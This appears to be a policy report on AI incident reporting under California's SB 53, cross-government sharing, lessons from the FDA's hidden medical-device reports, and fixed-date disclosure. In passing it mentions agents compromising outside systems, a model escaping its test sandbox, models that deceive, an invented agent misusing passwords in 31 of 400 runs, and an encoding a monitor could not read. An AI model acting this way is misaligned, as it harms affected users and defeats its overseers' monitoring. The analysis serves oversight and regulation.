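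Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack. The law's reporting section sets no deadline or order of priority for reviews, so staff could apparently leave a report of an ongoing attack unread for a month without violating that section.

An official could sort most reports by asking whether the activity is still going on, whether anyone at risk is unaware of it, and whether other developers probably have the same weakness. A continuing attack justifies phoning the developer the same day. In the Philadelphia case, the activity had stopped, but the police did not know the tip was false, and other developers might have left the same gap in their test instructions. A report about it would have called for quick warnings to the police and other developers, but no emergency response.

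Agencies also need staff to do this. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a duty to report does not automatically create the capacity to respond, and recommends developing both together.

Even a specialist agency can miss a report. In 2026, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found access keys and other internal CISA information in a public code repository. Nine emails about the problem went unanswered, and CISA learned of it from a journalist on 15 May, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge such reports within two or three business days and to keep them separate from customer support. AI regulators could adopt both practices for reports from outsiders.

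### Warning the people at risk

The developer usually knows most about whom its model has affected, so it should normally be the first to warn them. According to National Law Review, the October federal guidance is that developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not its final target. Developers should also give the affected parties' security staff timelines and transcripts. Such a warning is far more useful to a victim than a copy of a California filing, but it is voluntary.

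Sometimes the developer cannot identify the victims. TechRadar estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The victims included a security vendor and 14 other systems that had installed a malicious software package. Anyone can download a package from a public registry, so a developer may need the registry's help, or a public warning, to reach everyone who downloaded it.

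A regulator should step in if the developer has not warned people, or if the same danger threatens companies the developer has no dealings with. It is unclear whether Cal OES can do this, because SB 53 lists who may receive a report and affected companies are not on the list. The office could perhaps issue a warning in its own words without passing on the report, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

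Cal OES has a way to reach some potential victims. Its cybersecurity centre, whose page includes the reporting portal, offers the state's public bodies free membership of a national network for sharing information on cyber threats, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A warning sent through that network could reach a city government but might miss a private clinic.

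The regulator does not need to be certain before it warns people, because a false alarm may take up only a few hours of each recipient's time. A useful warning can be as short as an instruction to change a password. The regulator can leave out how the model found the password and which company trained the model.

### Passing reports to other agencies

The rules for sharing reports between governments depend on the kind of report.

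| Information | Who may pass it on | Who may receive it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident reports and protected employees' reports | Attorney General or Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security |
| California internal-use summaries | Nobody named | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Not among the reports that the law lets officials pass on |
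| Confidential information under the EU AI Act | European Commission and member states | Countries outside the EU | A confidentiality agreement with the country |
| Voluntary US federal reports | The developer | Centres at NIST and the NSA | The developer's choice, after any mandatory reports |

California's Attorney General and Cal OES can each decide whether to send an incident report to the federal government, and neither ever has to. They can send one that contains a trade secret if they have seriously considered the risk, and nothing in the reporting section requires them to ask the developer first. Because either office can act alone, a report is less likely to be held back if one of them is reluctant.

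The internal-use summaries are a bigger problem. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing these assessments, which they think are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. An assessment might reveal surprising progress in automating AI research, or deceptive behaviour that never led to a reportable incident. They warn that such information would be much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

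California seems to have a similar restriction, although its law does not state an outright ban. As a result, if a company's summary mentions that its new model deceives people more often, Cal OES apparently cannot send the summary to the federal government. Oddly, it can send a protected employee's report of the same finding.

The restriction is partly justified, because the summaries may describe unreleased models and companies might write less if they expected many readers. But California could let Cal OES share the summaries with one named federal centre, under the same need-to-know limit. The centre should agree in writing what it will withhold from federal records requests, since California's exemption would not apply to it.

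Sharing between countries takes more preparation. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the EU exchange information with other countries once the Commission and member states have confidentiality agreements with them. They argue that the United States should want such an agreement because the AI Office will receive reports that matter to American public safety. This is plausible even though most of the developers are American, since some cybersecurity breaches are reportable only in the EU. Governments should negotiate the agreement before they need it, because they are unlikely to finish one during an emergency.

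### Lessons for other developers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers and governments learn from one another to prevent harm. *Incident reporting* is usually one-way. A company notifies an authority after a particular event, normally because the law requires it. *Incident response* means containing the damage and recovering from it.

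The Forum worries that companies will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can itself create a duty to report. That concern is fair, but telling competitors about an event should not excuse a company from telling the regulator either, so the duty to report should depend only on the event.

The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities such as autonomy or skill at hacking. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. A company that learns how a competitor's model escaped its sandbox may therefore improve its own sandbox, but may not use the information to sell a better hacking model. This would be hard to police, because engineers cannot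 forget what they have read. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year, though this is its own assessment. xAI is not a member, and the Forum wants to bring in more developers.

A regulator can reach every developer, including those that have not joined a club. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving a government agency the power to investigate an incident's cause and then require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where one agency investigates accidents and another then makes rules.

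Requiring every developer to make the same change may go too far when their systems differ, because a fix that helps one could be useless at another. A less burdensome option is to send every developer a question and require an answer. After the Philadelphia incident, a regulator could have asked, "Do your instructions stop models from submitting forms on live websites during tests?" The question would not have revealed that the problem arose at Anthropic, and any developer that answered no would have known what to fix.

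US officials have plans for spreading lessons from AI incidents but do not yet have a system for doing so. California's November recommendations would have Cal OES investigate after any emergency shutdown of a model, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Such shutdowns would presumably be rare, so Cal OES should do the same after serious near misses. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to set up a group where organisations can exchange lessons from AI incidents, and to study what information they need to share.

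### California's annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) described this as annual publication beginning in 2027. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

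The first summary may contain very little because it will cover only critical safety incidents. Cal OES will presumably leave out the Hugging Face attack, which it judged to be below the threshold. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that little happened in 2026. Cal OES could reduce this risk by also stating how many reports it received about events that did not qualify.

#### Anonymity with five companies

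When only a few companies report, the others can expose the one responsible even if the published summary gives no identifying details. Suppose five developers file reports and the summary describes one escape from a test environment. The four that were not involved can truthfully say so to reporters, and they have good reason to, because customers might otherwise suspect them. If all four do, anyone following the news can work out that the escape happened at the fifth.

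Publishing only totals can still help a developer identify who had an incident. If the summary counts six escapes, a developer that reported two and has read public accounts of three others knows that one remains, and may be able to guess whose it was.

Cal OES could publish the total for a category only if at least three companies had contributed to it. With five companies, this rule would remove much of the summary. Suppose a category contains three reports, each equally likely to come from any of the five. The chance that each report came from a different company is (5 × 4 × 3) / 5³, or 48%, so Cal OES would have to withhold the total about half the time. It would always have to withhold totals of one or two.

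It would be better to publish the company's name with a short account of the event, and keep engineers' own statements confidential. Some companies might then report less, which is a real drawback. But withholding the name rarely keeps a company anonymous, and people who guess wrong can damage a company that did nothing. Anonymity is still useful for employees, and for general lessons that do not describe the event.

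The Legislature would have to change the law before Cal OES could name companies in its annual report. It may soon have an opportunity, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters.

### The medical-device reports that doctors could not see

For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept millions of medical device reports out of the database that doctors used to check device safety. The practice began as a reasonable way to save time. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of injury and malfunction reports a month, and many of the reports were so similar that a former official called the work "mind-numbing", according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

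Under *alternative summary reporting*, a manufacturer could ask the FDA for permission to stop filing individual reports of well-known problems with a device. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer sent it a spreadsheet instead, often every quarter. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions from 1997 onwards, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* by Jeff Shuren, then head of its device centre. The aim was to free staff to look for new and less understood risks.

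But doctors did not necessarily know about problems that the FDA knew well. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a surgical stapler lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched the public database and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

In 2016, companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports that the public could not see. The FDA had at first published a list of exempt devices but later stopped, so surgeons who checked the public database could not tell that reports were missing. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. The secrecy could also help companies sell staplers, because a sales representative could show a doctor only the few public reports.

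The FDA did not fully enforce its own limits on what companies could put in the spreadsheets. Manufacturers were supposed to report deaths publicly, except for some involving older heart valves. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths in the hidden records, 59 of them outside the exception. Companies appeared to have corrected only eight of the 59 in later summaries. The FDA replied that it normally asked manufacturers about such entries and that the entries made up 0.001% of all the summary reports.

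#### What changed

In 2017, the FDA began requiring a public "companion" report that gave the number of events in each quarterly summary. In March 2019, KFF Health News revealed that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents to the hidden database since 2016. That June, the FDA revoked the exemptions of the 13 manufacturers that still had them and released two decades of data.

KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents in the release, while ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* put the number at more than 6 million. The counts may differ because KFF Health News counted each report number only once, although some companies had used the same number for several events. ICIJ estimated that the release roughly doubled the number of public device reports.

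The FDA also combined its public and non-public reports on staplers and staples. There were 109,997 from 2011 to 2018, including 412 of deaths and 11,181 of serious injuries, according to ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*. More than half had been non-public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*.

In April 2019, the FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use into a higher-risk class. The FDA's *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples* explains that manufacturers would then have to notify the agency before selling these staplers and meet special safety requirements. The FDA later made the change.

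It is hard to know how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented, because a report does not prove that the device was at fault. But the FDA had been receiving these reports for years, and KFF Health News reports that the agency began reviewing stapler safety soon after the investigation appeared. This suggests that public attention prompted a safety review when confidential review of the reports had not.

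The replacement programme still allows summaries, but they are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. About 87% of device types are eligible. One public entry can stand for 156 events, so counting entries understates the number of events. Some summarising is probably unavoidable, because the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*.

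An AI regulator that receives eight to 20 reports a month has no such excuse. It may still want totals for routine events, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked, but these totals could gradually become another hidden database. To prevent this, the regulator should publish each company's figures and the list of behaviours that companies may report as totals. California's anonymous annual summary would give the public less information than the FDA's companion reports did from 2017, because those came from individual manufacturers every quarter.

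### Publishing on a fixed date

The Vanguard USA reported federal advice to publish details "as early as feasible". The advice sets no date, and the developer decides what is feasible. Google took roughly four months to confirm the break-in by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar.

Software security has a stricter custom, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing it, commonly 90 days later. The vendor can ask for more time but has to justify the delay. Help Net Security reports that CISA's guidance also tells vendors to avoid "silent fixes", in which they repair a flaw without telling anyone, and to assign public reference numbers to flaws they find themselves.

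A model's behaviour can be much harder to repair than a line of code. In the invented clinic example, an agent used a password without permission in 31 of 400 runs. Suppose the developer already sells the agent's model. Retraining it could take months and might only make the behaviour rarer. If publication had to wait for a complete repair, the finding might never be published.

Secrecy also protects people less from this kind of behaviour than from software flaws. A criminal has to know about a software flaw to exploit it, so hiding the flaw gives the vendor time to fix it. The agent misuses passwords without any criminal's help, and customers cannot take precautions until someone tells them. Suppose the agent misuses passwords 10 times a week, and a public warning would prevent four of these cases but inspire one deliberate misuse. Each week of secrecy would then lead to three more cases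 than publication would.

Publishing a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards could easily do more harm than withholding it, because most of the harm would come from people who had learned the prompt. The regulator should therefore publish the behaviour on a fixed date but allow longer delays for details that would help an attacker.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The developer, which discovered the deletion on 9 March, sends the regulator its first notice | The law sets the deadline |
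| 19 March | Customers receive a warning to keep passwords out of files that the agent can read | The developer, or the regulator if the developer has not acted |
| 10 June | The regulator publishes the company's name, the behaviour, the failure rate and progress on the repair | The law, because 90 days have passed |
| 10 July | The regulator publishes the encoding that the developer's monitor could not read, after a 30-day extension to let other companies fix the same weakness | An independent reviewer, who can extend the delay again |

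To get an extension, the developer should have to identify the passage that would help attackers and explain what someone will do to reduce the danger during the delay. An unfinished repair would not be enough reason to hide the behaviour itself. The regulator should also need the reviewer's permission for an extension, since the FDA's experience shows that an agency can become too comfortable with secrecy. The reviewer should publish a notice of each extension so that people can see how many reports are overdue.
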